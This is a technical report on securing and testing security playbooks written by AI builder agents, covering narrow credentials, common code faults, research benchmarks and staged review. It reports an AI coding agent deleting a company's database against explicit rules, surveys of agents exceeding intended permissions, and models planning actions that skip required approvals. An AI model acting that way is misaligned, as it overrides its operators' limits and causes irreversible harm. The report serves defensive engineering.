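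Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. Some later reports misidentify the token. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) calls it an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both identify it as a Railway token.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. According to Crane, Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and project tokens can also be limited to an environment. The token in question had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page didn't make the right choice obvious.

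Abdelwahab is probably right that Crane could have chosen a narrower token, since the post names the types. A project token limited to staging might well have prevented the loss. But that kind of limit only restricts where a token works. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications, offers permissions by type of action. Crane therefore has some reason to complain that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes.

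Railway later recovered the data, though Crane didn't yet know this when writing. It now keeps volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours so that customers can undo the deletion. The agent deleted the data even though Crane's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions told it not to run destructive commands. Telling a builder agent in its instructions not to disable administrators is similarly weak protection. A credential that can't disable them is much stronger, because the outside system enforces the limit whatever the agent writes.

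PocketOS wasn't running a security playbook, and Sentinel's agent works in a hosted editor, where it should have fewer stray files to search. The mistake with the token could happen in either setting. Before putting a credential into an Integration Profile, an engineer can use a test account to try an action the credential shouldn't allow, and confirm that the other system refuses.

### How often agents have too much access

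In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, 53% of organisations said their agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". The survey polled 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025, according to the Alliance's press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

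Only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed intended permissions. Zenity's chief executive concluded from this that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That overstates the result, because some respondents answered "occasionally", which is not routine, and the remaining 39% gave neither answer.

An agent can go beyond what was "intended" while using only the access it was given. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), for example, a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers emails one of them instead. The 53% therefore covers both agents that improvise and credentials that allow too much. Both problems apply to a builder agent, but mainly the second applies to a finished playbook, because its code is fixed and it doesn't improvise.

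*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals from January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how their agents identify themselves, 43% of respondents said they used shared service accounts, 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity, and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third didn't know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often get more access than they need, though most of those agreed only "somewhat".

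Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), found that 68% of organisations review agents' permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents. The survey covered 418 professionals, according to The Paypers, and was sponsored by Token Security, which also sells products in this field. A team could likewise delete a playbook but forget its application in Entra ID, leaving a working secret that can still disable accounts.

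The same survey found that 65% of organisations had an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, compared with 47% in the Zenity survey a few months earlier. Differences in samples or wording could explain much of that gap, so neither figure is a reliable incident rate. None of the surveys reports security playbooks separately from other uses of agents.

### Limiting the example playbook's permissions

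Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. A team can work towards this for a generated playbook in six steps.

The list of API calls should be complete and come from the Python code, since the agent's diagram may leave some out. The seven-line playbook looks up an account, disables it, creates a ticket and posts a message. The more careful request in the previous section adds a fifth call, which comments on the incident when the lookup fails.

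**The playbook needs only the narrowest permission that covers each call.** In Microsoft Graph, `User.Read.All` lets the playbook look up users, and adding `User.EnableDisableAccount.All` lets it enable and disable accounts. An engineer in a hurry might choose `User.ReadWrite.All`, which covers both calls but also lets the playbook edit, create and delete users. The ServiceNow account needs only to create tickets in the security queue, and the messaging credential only to post in one channel.

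Sometimes even the narrowest permission available allows more than the playbook needs. Graph's permission for commenting on an incident, `SecurityIncident.ReadWrite.All`, also lets a program change the incident's status. The playbook wouldn't need this permission if the team had it report a failed lookup in the security channel instead of in an incident comment.

**Each playbook and environment should have separate credentials.** For Graph, separate test and production profiles are not enough, because both use the same address. A second application registered in the same tenant with the same permissions is no safer for testing, since it reaches the same employees. The test profile should either use a separate test tenant or lack permission to disable accounts.

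Microsoft's limit of 500 integrations per tenant makes complete separation difficult for tenants with many playbooks. The example playbook needs three profiles for production and three for testing, so a tenant with the maximum of 100 generated playbooks, all like this one, would need 600 profiles. A team near the limit could share read-only credentials among enrichment playbooks and keep separate ones for containment.

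The playbook should not disable privileged accounts. To disable people who hold privileged administrator roles through Graph, an application also needs a sufficiently powerful administrator role in Entra ID. If the team doesn't assign one to the playbook's application, Graph should reject those requests even when the code is wrong. The team can confirm this with a test administrator account. The finance director and the account that runs payroll overnight probably have no administrator role, so this safeguard won't protect them and they need to be on the list of exceptions in the code.

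An engineer chooses an expiry date when creating a client secret. The date matters more for generated playbooks because their triggers can't expire, whereas rules for Logic Apps playbooks can. Once the secret expires, the playbook can't obtain a token and fails at the account lookup, before it changes anything. This stops forgotten playbooks, but it also stops ones the team still relies on, so someone has to be responsible for renewing the secret on time.

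**A second person should activate the playbook.** The author shouldn't also approve the application's permissions, activate the playbook or write its rule. It's unclear whether Sentinel's roles can enforce all of this. Bertram lists the Contributor role only for creating rules, which would let a team withhold it from authors. ShiranShuster lists it as a requirement for building and deploying generated playbooks. If that's right, authors need the role too, and the team has to enforce the separation through its approval procedure. The team can still leave admin consent to an identity administrator outside the SOC, so that an author can't expand the playbook's permissions alone.

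The table compares the result with a common shortcut, a single application with `User.ReadWrite.All` and a powerful administrator role, which every playbook shares.

| | Credentials for this playbook only | One broad shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Yes | Yes |
| Edit, create or delete accounts | No | Yes |
| Disable a privileged administrator | No | Yes |
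| Effect of revoking the credential in an emergency | This playbook stops | Every playbook that uses it stops |
| Name in the directory's logs | This playbook's application | The shared application, whichever playbook acted |
| Effect of a missed renewal date | This playbook fails | All of them fail together |

The first row is the same in both columns. Least privilege restricts the kinds of action a playbook can take, but this playbook has to disable accounts, and the Graph permission for that doesn't limit how many it can disable. With the narrow credentials, a faulty rule could still disable the accounts of nearly all 5,000 employees.

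The narrow credentials also take time to set up. In Baron's survey, 23% of respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days of engineering work, and 20% said four to ten days. A builder agent can write the playbook in minutes, so the credentials may well become the slowest part of the job, and teams will be tempted to reuse an existing profile. A team that can't do this work for every playbook should start with the playbooks that disable accounts or isolate machines.

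## Which errors generated playbooks contain and how often

Narrow permissions can prevent the account-disabling playbook from deleting users, but it can still disable the wrong accounts if the builder agent's code is wrong. Researchers have measured whether language models produce valid playbook files, whether their response plans match an expert's, and whether the workflows they write run. No published study seems to have measured how often a builder agent's playbooks take the correct actions in a working SOC.

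### Seven faults in the account-disabling playbook

Each fault below changes or leaves out one thing in the seven-line playbook.

| Error | Faulty line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alert field | Line 2: `name = alert.display_name` | Two employees are called John Doe, and the playbook may look up the wrong one |
| No branch for an empty value | Line 3: `account = first(get("/users/" + name))` | If the alert has no name, the playbook requests the list of users and takes the first |
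| Invented API call | Line 5: `post("/users/" + name + "/disable")` | Microsoft Graph has no such request, so the account stays on |
| Selector that matches too many accounts | Line 3: `accounts = users whose name starts with "john.doe"` | The playbook also disables john.doerr |
| Action repeated on retry | Line 6: `until ServiceNow replies: open a ticket` | If the reply gets lost, the playbook opens ticket after ticket |
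| Failure reported as success | Line 7: `post("Account disabled")`, whatever happened in line 5 | The team moves on while the attacker is still logged in |
| Faithful version of an ambiguous request | Before line 5: `post("Disabling " + name)` | The request said to notify the team first, and the author meant the team to have time to object |

The invented call is the easiest of these mistakes to notice because Graph rejects it and returns an error. A playbook with any of the other six can run to the end without an error. When a selector is too broad, the playbook still creates a ticket and a message for every employee it locks out, so the record looks orderly.

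Retries do less harm in line 5 than in line 6, because disabling an account twice has the same result as disabling it once. But if an analyst re-enables the account between attempts, the retry locks the employee out again.

A stronger model won't necessarily fix an error caused by an ambiguous request, because the code does what the author asked for and a human programmer might have written the same line. Microsoft acknowledges that its generator writes better first drafts when the request is clear and detailed.

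### Three measures of correctness

Studies of generated playbooks use the word "correct" for three different things:

- Valid syntax means that the file follows the rules of its language or format, so software can load it.
- Agreement with an expert means that the playbook has the same steps, in the same order, as one that an expert wrote.
- Correct effect means that the right account ends up disabled in the live system and every other account stays on.

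The selector that catches john.doerr is valid code, and the playbook's diagram matches that of an expert's version, with a lookup, a condition, a containment action, a ticket and a message. But the playbook still disables the wrong person's account. A generated playbook can also differ from the expert's without causing harm, for example by opening the ticket before it disables the account.

Syntax is the easiest of the three to measure, because a program can check thousands of files. Measuring agreement requires an expert to write reference playbooks. Measuring whether a playbook has the correct effect requires a system to run it on and someone who knows what should have happened, which may be why so few studies attempt it.

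### Valid syntax and the CACAO format

CACAO, the OASIS standard for playbooks, makes syntax easy to check. A CACAO playbook is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and a published schema lists the fields it must contain. The workflow can use eight types of step: start, end, action, conditional, loop, parallel, switch (which picks one of several branches) and playbook-action (which runs another playbook). The format also records the commands to run, the targets they act on and the "agents" that run them, which can be people or software. In the account example, the command is the Graph request in line 5 and the target is Entra ID.

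Few organisations keep their playbooks in such a form. Most are still prose in Word documents, PDFs and internal wikis, according to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), and software can't run them. In *From Legacy to Standard*, Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could convert older playbooks into CACAO. They took 40 playbooks from three SOAR products (20 from Phantom, 10 each from Fortinet and Demisto) and translated ten of them by hand as references. All 40 were already structured files, which are easier to convert than prose. The results describe older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

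The researchers split each conversion into four tasks: extract the playbook's general details, list its steps, fill in each step, and collect the variables. A checker compared the output with the schema. Asking for the whole playbook at once tripled syntax errors. Adding short extracts from the CACAO specification to the prompt cut errors by about 83% for the OpenAI models. In a separate test, the researchers sent the checker's error messages back to the model up to five times, and both OpenAI models ended with almost no syntax errors.

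That result covers less than it seems to because Akbari Gurabi and colleagues had changed the schema to ignore fields they didn't extract, including commands, agents and targets. A converted version of the account playbook could therefore pass with a step named "disable account" but no command to carry it out. They also warn that pushing a model to fill in every field can lead it to invent values for fields it should leave blank.

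To measure agreement with the expert versions, they counted the steps and links that needed to be added, removed or changed to turn one workflow into the other, then divided by the total number of steps and links in both. Identical workflows score 0, and GPT-4o averaged about 0.15. If each version had seven steps and seven links, that would be about four changes. One of them could be adding a missing branch for a failed lookup.

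*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) describes a larger system that covers an incident from detection to closure. Its second stage writes the kind of search query that a playbook's enrichment step needs, although the system doesn't write playbooks. The researchers gave GPT-4o lists of permitted keywords, examples of working queries and the official documentation for two SIEM products, IBM QRadar and Google SecOps. With this help, 88% of the queries ran without changes, while nearly all the queries that models wrote without it needed editing.

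The same queries scored 0.384 on BLEU, which compares wording with a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The best unaided model scored 0.149. Neither the BLEU score nor the 88% measures whether the queries were correct, because a query worded differently from the reference can find the same records, and a query that runs without errors can use the wrong field.

The other two stages make judgements instead of writing code. In the first, three models vote on whether a log entry is critical. On 20,000 real entries, Saju and Azim measured 82.8% accuracy, and the vote marked 12% of non-critical entries as critical. In the last stage, models predict the code with which an analyst would close an incident, such as "false positive". GPT-4o-mini scored 78.3% both with and without the evidence from the system's queries. Gemma 3n rose from 73.2% to 84.8% with the evidence, and combining the two models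 gave 90%. Saju and Azim therefore overstate the effect of the evidence when they credit it with raising accuracy from 78.3% to 90%.

Saju and Azim also cite results for CyberPlaybookLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Paduraru and colleagues trained to write CACAO playbooks from incident descriptions. Its output fitted the schema 96.8% of the time, but its precision on the mitigation steps was 84.3%.

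### Agreement with an expert's response

Early work on playbook writing judged suggestions by comparing them with existing playbooks. Kremer and colleagues counted a suggestion as correct if it matched the next step in the original playbook, and their system's top three suggestions included that step more than 92% of the time. Later studies ask models for a whole response plan.

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a system built on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on 68,000 examples of incident data paired with correct answers. The system looks up current information about the threat, has the model propose three next actions, and simulates the rest of the recovery after each one. It then picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. The test compared the system's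 plans with reference responses, using logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false positives.

| System | Ineffective or unnecessary actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| The trained 14-billion-parameter model with planning | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full size) | 12.0% | 4.5% |

The first two systems differ less in failed recoveries than repeated runs do, so only the difference in ineffective or unnecessary actions is convincing. Most of the benefit came from training and planning. Without the training, 20.5% of actions were ineffective or unnecessary. The general models in the table are also much weaker than those of late 2026, and the plans are text for a person to follow, so the results don't cover errors in API calls.

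The paper also proves that its planning step avoids useless actions under certain conditions. At least one of the three candidates must be useful, the system must run enough simulations, and the following must hold:

```
δ > 2 × η × J × (J' + 1)
```

Here δ is the smallest amount by which a useful action shortens the recovery, and η measures how much the model's predictions of an action's outcome differ from reality, on a scale from 0 to 2. J is the longest expected recovery from any starting state, and J' is the model's estimate of it. If J and J' are both 13 actions and δ is 1 action, η has to be below 1/364, or about 0.003, so the model must predict outcomes almost perfectly.

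In theory, hallucinations should have become exponentially rarer as the number of candidates grew, but the measured decline was roughly linear, which suggests that the theory's conditions didn't fully hold. Hammar and colleagues ran only three simulations per action to save time. They advise that, in most cases, a person should check the actions before anyone carries them out.

### How the hallucination-resistant method checks an action

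The same researchers then added a way for the system to decline to answer. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, count an action as hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time to finish the task. Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist is one of their examples. Their method works as follows:

1. The model proposes three possible next actions.
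2. For each one, the model predicts how much longer the recovery would take afterwards.
3. The system calculates a consistency score from the spread of the three predictions.
4. If the score is above 0.9, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.
5. Otherwise it rejects all three and collects feedback, for example by trying the best candidate in a virtual copy of the network or asking an expert. It adds the feedback to the prompt and starts again.

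With the settings in the experiment, the score is:

```
score = exp(-0.9 × variance of the three predictions)
```

Identical predictions score 1. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2/3 and score about 0.55, so the system would reject those actions. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three have to be the same to pass, since even 10, 10 and 11 score only 0.82.

The check compares the model's predictions with each other, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. In the account example, the model might propose three ways to lock out the wrong John Doe and predict the same recovery time for each, and the check would then give a perfect score of 1.

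To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which they had judged the system's choice to be a hallucination. They wanted at most 5% of such sets to pass. For 100 examples, the paper's formula sets the threshold at the 96th-lowest score, which guarantees that a new hallucinated choice has at most a 5% chance of passing.

This guarantee holds only if the examples are independent of one another and the new case comes from the same distribution. An organisation with different systems, or one facing a new kind of attack, can't assume that. The guarantee also depends on whether the researchers labelled the hallucinations correctly.

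The 5% limits the average share of hallucinated actions that pass the check, not the share of accepted actions that are wrong. Suppose the model proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are hallucinated. On average, up to 4 of those pass. If 4 do, along with 10 of the 20 good actions, then 4 of the 14 accepted actions are wrong, or 29%, and the guarantee still holds. To estimate the share of accepted actions that are wrong, a team would also need to know how often its model hallucinates and how often the check rejects good actions.

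The researchers tested the system on 25 incidents from the same datasets and wrote the reference plans themselves. Recovery took 12.0 actions on average, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models. The hallucination rate rose from 2% to 6% when the system could not reject all three candidates. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. Sentinel's generator has no documented check of this kind. To add one, a team would need a virtual copy of its network or an expert to supply the feedback.

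### Plans that skip approval

A plan can contain sensible actions and still break an organisation's rules about who must approve them. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plan responses to 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. The models chose from five actions. Isolating or restoring a machine required approval.

| Model | Plans that broke an approval rule, without the rules in the prompt | With the rules in the prompt |
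|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Including the rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude much worse. Someone who asks a builder agent for an approval gate should therefore check that the code contains one.

These rates need careful interpretation because the models could return only a list of actions, with no way to write "ask for approval first", and an analyst was meant to review the list anyway. The analysts' own plans broke no rules, but Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs and treated isolation steps as approved when they converted the analysts' records into actions. None of those records included restoring a machine.

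Across all runs, the study counted 431 rule violations for restoring a machine and 35 for isolating one. These figures equal the numbers of restore and isolate actions that the models proposed but the analysts had not recorded. The counts therefore measure how often the models differed from the analysts at least as much as how often the models broke the rules.

The models also left out actions. The analysts reset administrator passwords in 191 of the 200 incidents. Over four runs for each of those incidents, the models' plans omitted that step 515 times, or about two-thirds of the time. If an attacker has stolen a password, that omission could matter more than an unapproved restore.

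### Whether generated workflows run

*MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of a builder agent. The researchers built 100 small projects, each with about nine tools, from public templates for n8n, a general workflow automation platform. They tested 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on parts of the job and then on a larger piece of it.

Putting shuffled steps back in order was fairly easy, and the best model scored 88.5%. Writing individual tools was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 63.8% of its tools passing their own tests. When the researchers combined all of a model's tools for each project, no model had more than 45% of its projects pass. In the last task, models received the first half of a workflow and had to write the rest, along with the program to run it. Gemini 3 Pro produced output that ran in 57% of cases, Claude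 Sonnet 4.5 in 15% and GPT-5.2 in 13%.

Yang and colleagues sorted 743 of the failures automatically by their error messages:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A call with arguments the tool doesn't accept | 31.9% |
| Syntax errors and failed imports | 24.8% |
| Wrong data types | 16.0% |
| Logic and order of steps | 13.5% |
| Other runtime errors | 9.6% |
| Errors in reading data | 4.3% |

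The largest group of errors resembles the invented parameter in the account example. Silent faults are probably missing from these figures, because a workflow that ran to the end on the wrong account could count as a success.

The 57% figure is a poor estimate for today's products. Each model in the study had one attempt and couldn't run or correct its code, whereas Microsoft's and Splunk's agents can test a playbook and revise it. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. But the study used simulated services, which ruled out failures from expired credentials, rate limits and network faults. The finding most likely to remain true is that parts which pass their own tests often fail when combined. For example, a step that looks up a user and a step that disables the account can each be correct but fail together if the first returns "john.doe" and the second expects the full sign-in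 name.

*Chat2Workflow* (2026), a benchmark from Zhejiang University and Tencent, reports similar results. It tests whether models can build workflows that users can load into two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze. The models often understood the general intention but struggled to produce workflows that were correct, stable and able to run, especially when the requirements were complex or changed partway through.

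### Security flaws in the code

Code can work and still be unsafe, for example if it inserts text from an alert into a command without checking it. The most recent large test of this is *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. It gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks in seven languages, including Python. The instructions described only what the code should do, and hidden tests checked both function and security.

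Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked, but far fewer were also secure. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 25.1% of its solutions passing both the functional and the security tests. The other agents ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. These models are recent, so the weakness is not limited to older ones.

The researchers built every task from a real vulnerability, so each one contained a known trap. Many playbooks have nothing comparable, so the three-quarters figure can't be applied to generated playbooks in general. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower figure for ordinary code. In an earlier analysis of 7,703 files in public repositories that developers had attributed to AI tools, Schreiber and Tippe found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1%. That analysis covers older models and counts only detectable flaws. A playbook that handles text from outside the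 organisation is closer to the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark tested agents without mentioning security requirements, so whoever requests such a playbook should state them in the request.

### What Microsoft has published

Microsoft tested the effects of its generator's playbooks. Its teams wrote sample requests for tasks such as containing malware and responding to phishing, reviewed the code, and ran the playbooks in laboratory environments to check, for instance, whether one meant to quarantine a device actually isolated it. These effects are the right thing to measure, although a laboratory lacks the duplicate names and incomplete alerts of a real company.

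The application card gives no results from these tests, so its claim that most first attempts are workable could mean 51% or 99%. The card attributes the workable attempts to a model "optimized for quick inference", but fast inference is no reason to expect correct code. It also doesn't define "workable", so a playbook that loads, runs and disables john.doerr might qualify. For the claim to be useful to a buyer, Microsoft would have to publish the number and difficulty of the requests, the share of playbooks that had the intended effect without editing, and the number that changed something they shouldn't have.

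## Reviewing and testing a playbook before activation

Microsoft hasn't published error rates for its generator, so teams have to check each playbook themselves before activating it. A thorough check has six steps: review the plan, read the code, replay past alerts, try empty and malformed values, run the playbook in a staging environment, and then run it on live alerts with its actions logged but not carried out. The later steps take more effort but test the playbook under more realistic conditions.

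### Reading the plan and the code

A mistake in the plan takes one sentence to fix. Bertram suggests checking that the plan uses the right alert fields and Integration Profiles, has a branch for missing values, and includes no unrequested destructive actions. The plan should also keep passwords and keys out of comments and record enough for an analyst to understand later what the playbook did.

Plan review is the best chance to catch an ambiguous request, because the author is still there to explain it. If the author wanted colleagues to have time to object before an account was disabled, a plan that lists "post message" and "disable account" with no wait between them reveals the misunderstanding. Plan review can't catch faults that the agent introduces later, when it turns the plan into code.

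A reviewer should start with the actions the code takes. In most web APIs a GET request only reads data, so a text search for POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE finds most of the requests that could change something. For each one, the reviewer works out what it changes and how the code chose its target. In the account playbook, the reviewer traces `name` back from the disable request in line 5, through the lookup in line 3, to the alert field in line 2. The reviewer should also check loops, because a containment action inside a loop can affect many accounts.

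A careful reader will probably notice a prefix match that also catches john.doerr, an endless retry, or a message that reports success even when the action failed. An invented API call is harder to spot because it looks plausible, but the reviewer can check it against the API's documentation. Reading the code doesn't show what the organisation's data look like, so `alert.display_name` seems harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the company employs two John Does.

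The trigger needs the same inspection. Weidel and Ninichuck asked Gemini for a playbook that responds to malware alerts from CrowdStrike, an endpoint security product. The trigger Gemini wrote looked for a particular product name, but every alert from a Google SecOps rule has the product name "Rules", so the playbook would never have started. They found the fault by inspecting the trigger and corrected it by hand. Testing the playbook on a chosen alert could easily have missed it, because the tester starts the run instead of the trigger. Sentinel's test on an alert ID has the same gap, since the user normally writes the rule that connects the playbook to its alerts after the test.

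### Replaying past alerts

In a replay, the team runs the playbook on alerts that the SOC has already closed and compares what the playbook would have done with what the analysts did. The replay should be a dry run, but products differ in how many of the playbook's actions they block during one.

Splunk SOAR has the clearest switch, called Safe Mode. According to Splunk, turning it on makes a playbook read-only, so the playbook can't run actions that write. Each app (the component that connects Splunk to another product) defines which of its actions count as writing, so an engineer should check how the directory app classifies "disable account" before relying on Safe Mode.

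A harmful step that the tester overlooks can run for real in both Cortex XSIAM's debugger and the sandbox of Tines, another automation product. Palo Alto Networks' *Test your playbook* warns that tasks in the XSIAM debugger "still execute normally", so the tester has to mark each harmful task to be skipped and supply any output that later steps need. Tines lets users record a real run and replay it in the sandbox, but the sandbox still sends any request that the user hasn't replaced with a mock, according to *How do I test a story without triggering live actions?*, an answer on the company's forum.

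Google is less clear about whether simulated playbooks can contact outside systems. Google Cloud's *Validate case workflows with test cases* describes a test case as a sandboxed copy that contains one alert, for use in the Playbook Simulator. On Google's forum, vanitharaj1208 (2025) reported that a simulated run passed the wrong case number while creating a ServiceNow incident. Another user explained that the simulator makes a temporary case for each run. The exchange suggests that simulated playbooks can still contact outside systems, so a team should first check with a harmless action.

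Sentinel's generator has no documented read-only switch. A team could ask the agent for an option that logs the disable request instead of sending it, but the team would then have to trust more generated code. It is safer to run the playbook with a test profile that lacks permission to disable accounts, along with a test queue and a test channel. Graph then rejects the disable request in line 5, whatever the code contains. The team can also see how the playbook handles a failed containment action, including whether line 7 still announces "Account disabled".

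Replaying past alerts is good at exposing wrong alert fields, selectors that match too many accounts, and conditions that let false positives through. The most useful output is a list of the accounts the playbook would have disabled, next to the analysts' decisions. Any listed account the analysts left enabled needs an explanation. Replay doesn't test whether the containment action works, because the action never runs. Directory lookups also use current data, so an employee who has left since the alert may appear as "not found".

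### Empty and malformed values

Past alerts mostly contain ordinary values, so someone has to add unusual ones to the tests. *Playbook for Disabling Azure User*, a question on Palo Alto Networks' forum, is about almost the same playbook as the running example. The poster needed the user principal name, but their alerts identified users in the form domain\user.

shubham8agar (2025), in *Unresolved Expression in Google SecOps Playbook Output After Action Failure*, describes a stranger case. When an action failed, its output sometimes remained as the raw placeholder text instead of becoming empty. A playbook that only checks for an empty name would carry on and search the directory for a user with the placeholder's name.

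For the account playbook, a basic set of tests could look like this:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The alert has no user name | Stop and report the problem, without a directory lookup |
| The name is `john.doe`, with no domain | Build the full sign-in name from another field, or stop |
| The name is `CONTOSO\john.doe` | Convert it reliably, or stop |
| The name is placeholder text from a failed step | Stop and report the problem |
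| The name matches two accounts | Disable neither and ask an analyst |
| The account is on the emergency list | Leave it on and notify the team |
| ServiceNow doesn't answer | Retry at most once, then post the error in the security channel |

Palo Alto Networks' debugger suits this work because it starts with an empty mock issue by default and lets testers override any task's output. Sentinel's generator writes its own tests, as ShiranShuster notes, but the same agent also writes the playbook. If the agent wrongly assumed that every alert contains a full sign-in name, its test data probably contain one too, so a person should choose the test values. These tests find missing branches only for the unusual cases that somebody thought of, so the team should add a test whenever a live alert contains something unexpected.

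### Staging, then live alerts with actions logged

A staging environment is a separate copy of the systems involved, where the playbook can carry out its real actions without harming anyone. For the account example, it could be a test tenant with invented employees, including two John Does and a john.doerr. After each run, the tester checks the directory to see which accounts are disabled instead of trusting the playbook's message. Staging exposes invented API calls and false reports of success. It also exposes duplicate tickets if the tester blocks ServiceNow's reply.

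Testing can also expose missing permissions if the test runs under the same account as the live playbook. In Cortex XSOAR 6, the debugger uses the permissions of the logged-in user, not those of the system's dBot account, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Playbook Testing*. A test run by an administrator could therefore succeed even though the live playbook would fail.

A staging tenant lacks the real company's thousands of accounts and old naming schemes. Moving the playbook out of staging is also risky because someone has to connect it to production credentials. Marcel_Graewer couldn't tell from Microsoft's documentation how a team should promote a generated playbook from staging to production. If the company's change process requires it, Bertram recommends saving the code in the company's own repository. This also lets the team confirm that it is activating the file it tested.

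In the last step, the playbook runs on live alerts but logs its containment actions instead of performing them. Microsoft suggests this "monitoring-only mode" for new playbooks. In Sentinel, the code has to write the log itself, for example to a channel, because generated playbooks return no output when they run. Bertram adds that the results of triggered runs appear in the incident's Activity tab, not in the Sentinel Health table.

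This is the first step that tests the automation rule. The team can compare the number of alerts that should have started the playbook with the number of runs, and see how many accounts the playbook would disable each day. The team still won't learn what happens after a real account is disabled, such as an overnight payroll job failing because it used that account.

### How many tests are enough

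Suppose a playbook handles a share *p* of its alerts wrongly. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
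| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Passing a single test proves very little, because a playbook that fails on 19 alerts out of 20 would still pass one test in 20. *Changing the Account Name Entity Mapping in Microsoft Sentinel* (sagiyagen365, 2026) explains that Sentinel's Account Name field used to contain a full sign-in name in some cases and only the part before the "@" in others. A Logic Apps playbook that needed the full name could pass on one alert and fail on the next.

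A playbook that passes 300 tests can still have a 1% failure rate, which at 20 runs a day means a wrong result every five days on average. A person has to decide the correct outcome for each test alert, since finishing without an error doesn't count as a pass. At two minutes per alert, 300 tests take ten hours. A team might reasonably spend that long on a playbook that disables accounts and much less on one that only does enrichment. If a test fails and the agent repairs the code, the count should start again with fresh alerts, because the agent has fitted the new version to the old ones.

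The formula assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Three hundred alerts from one attack on one afternoon may amount to little more than a single test. A random sample can also miss rare alert types. If one alert in 1,000 names an emergency account, a random sample of 300 alerts has a 74% chance of including none. The playbook could mishandle every alert of that type and still have an overall failure rate of 0.1%, far below the 1% bound. The team should therefore seek out rare types and count them separately. If the playbook passes ten tests on alerts about administrators, the upper bound on its failure rate for those alerts is 26%, however many ordinary alerts it has handled correctly.

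The bound also applies only while the alerts and connected systems stay the same. For example, Sentinel standardised the Account Name field on 1 July 2026, after which comparisons between that field and a full sign-in name could stop matching. Tests in June would not have revealed this problem, even if all 300 passed.

Some changes break automation without producing an error. *Sentinel SOAR migration to Unified portal* (AnthonyPorter, 2026) reports that automation rules based on incident titles stop matching after a move to the Defender portal but still appear active. Microsoft also lists data that disappear in the move, including the Description field in the incident table. Saved tests help because a team can rerun them before and after each announced change.

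### What human reviewers are likely to catch

Microsoft's application card for Sentinel says "Human review is mandatory". However, the software only requires a user to enable the playbook, which they can do without reading it. The card also says that malicious intent "would likely be caught during review" because the code is visible. It reports no test of this claim, and it warns elsewhere that users may accept wrong AI output because the mistakes are hard to detect.

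Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, supports the warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Rejecting a playbook also takes extra effort, because the reviewer has to explain the fault and test a new version instead of approving it with one click.

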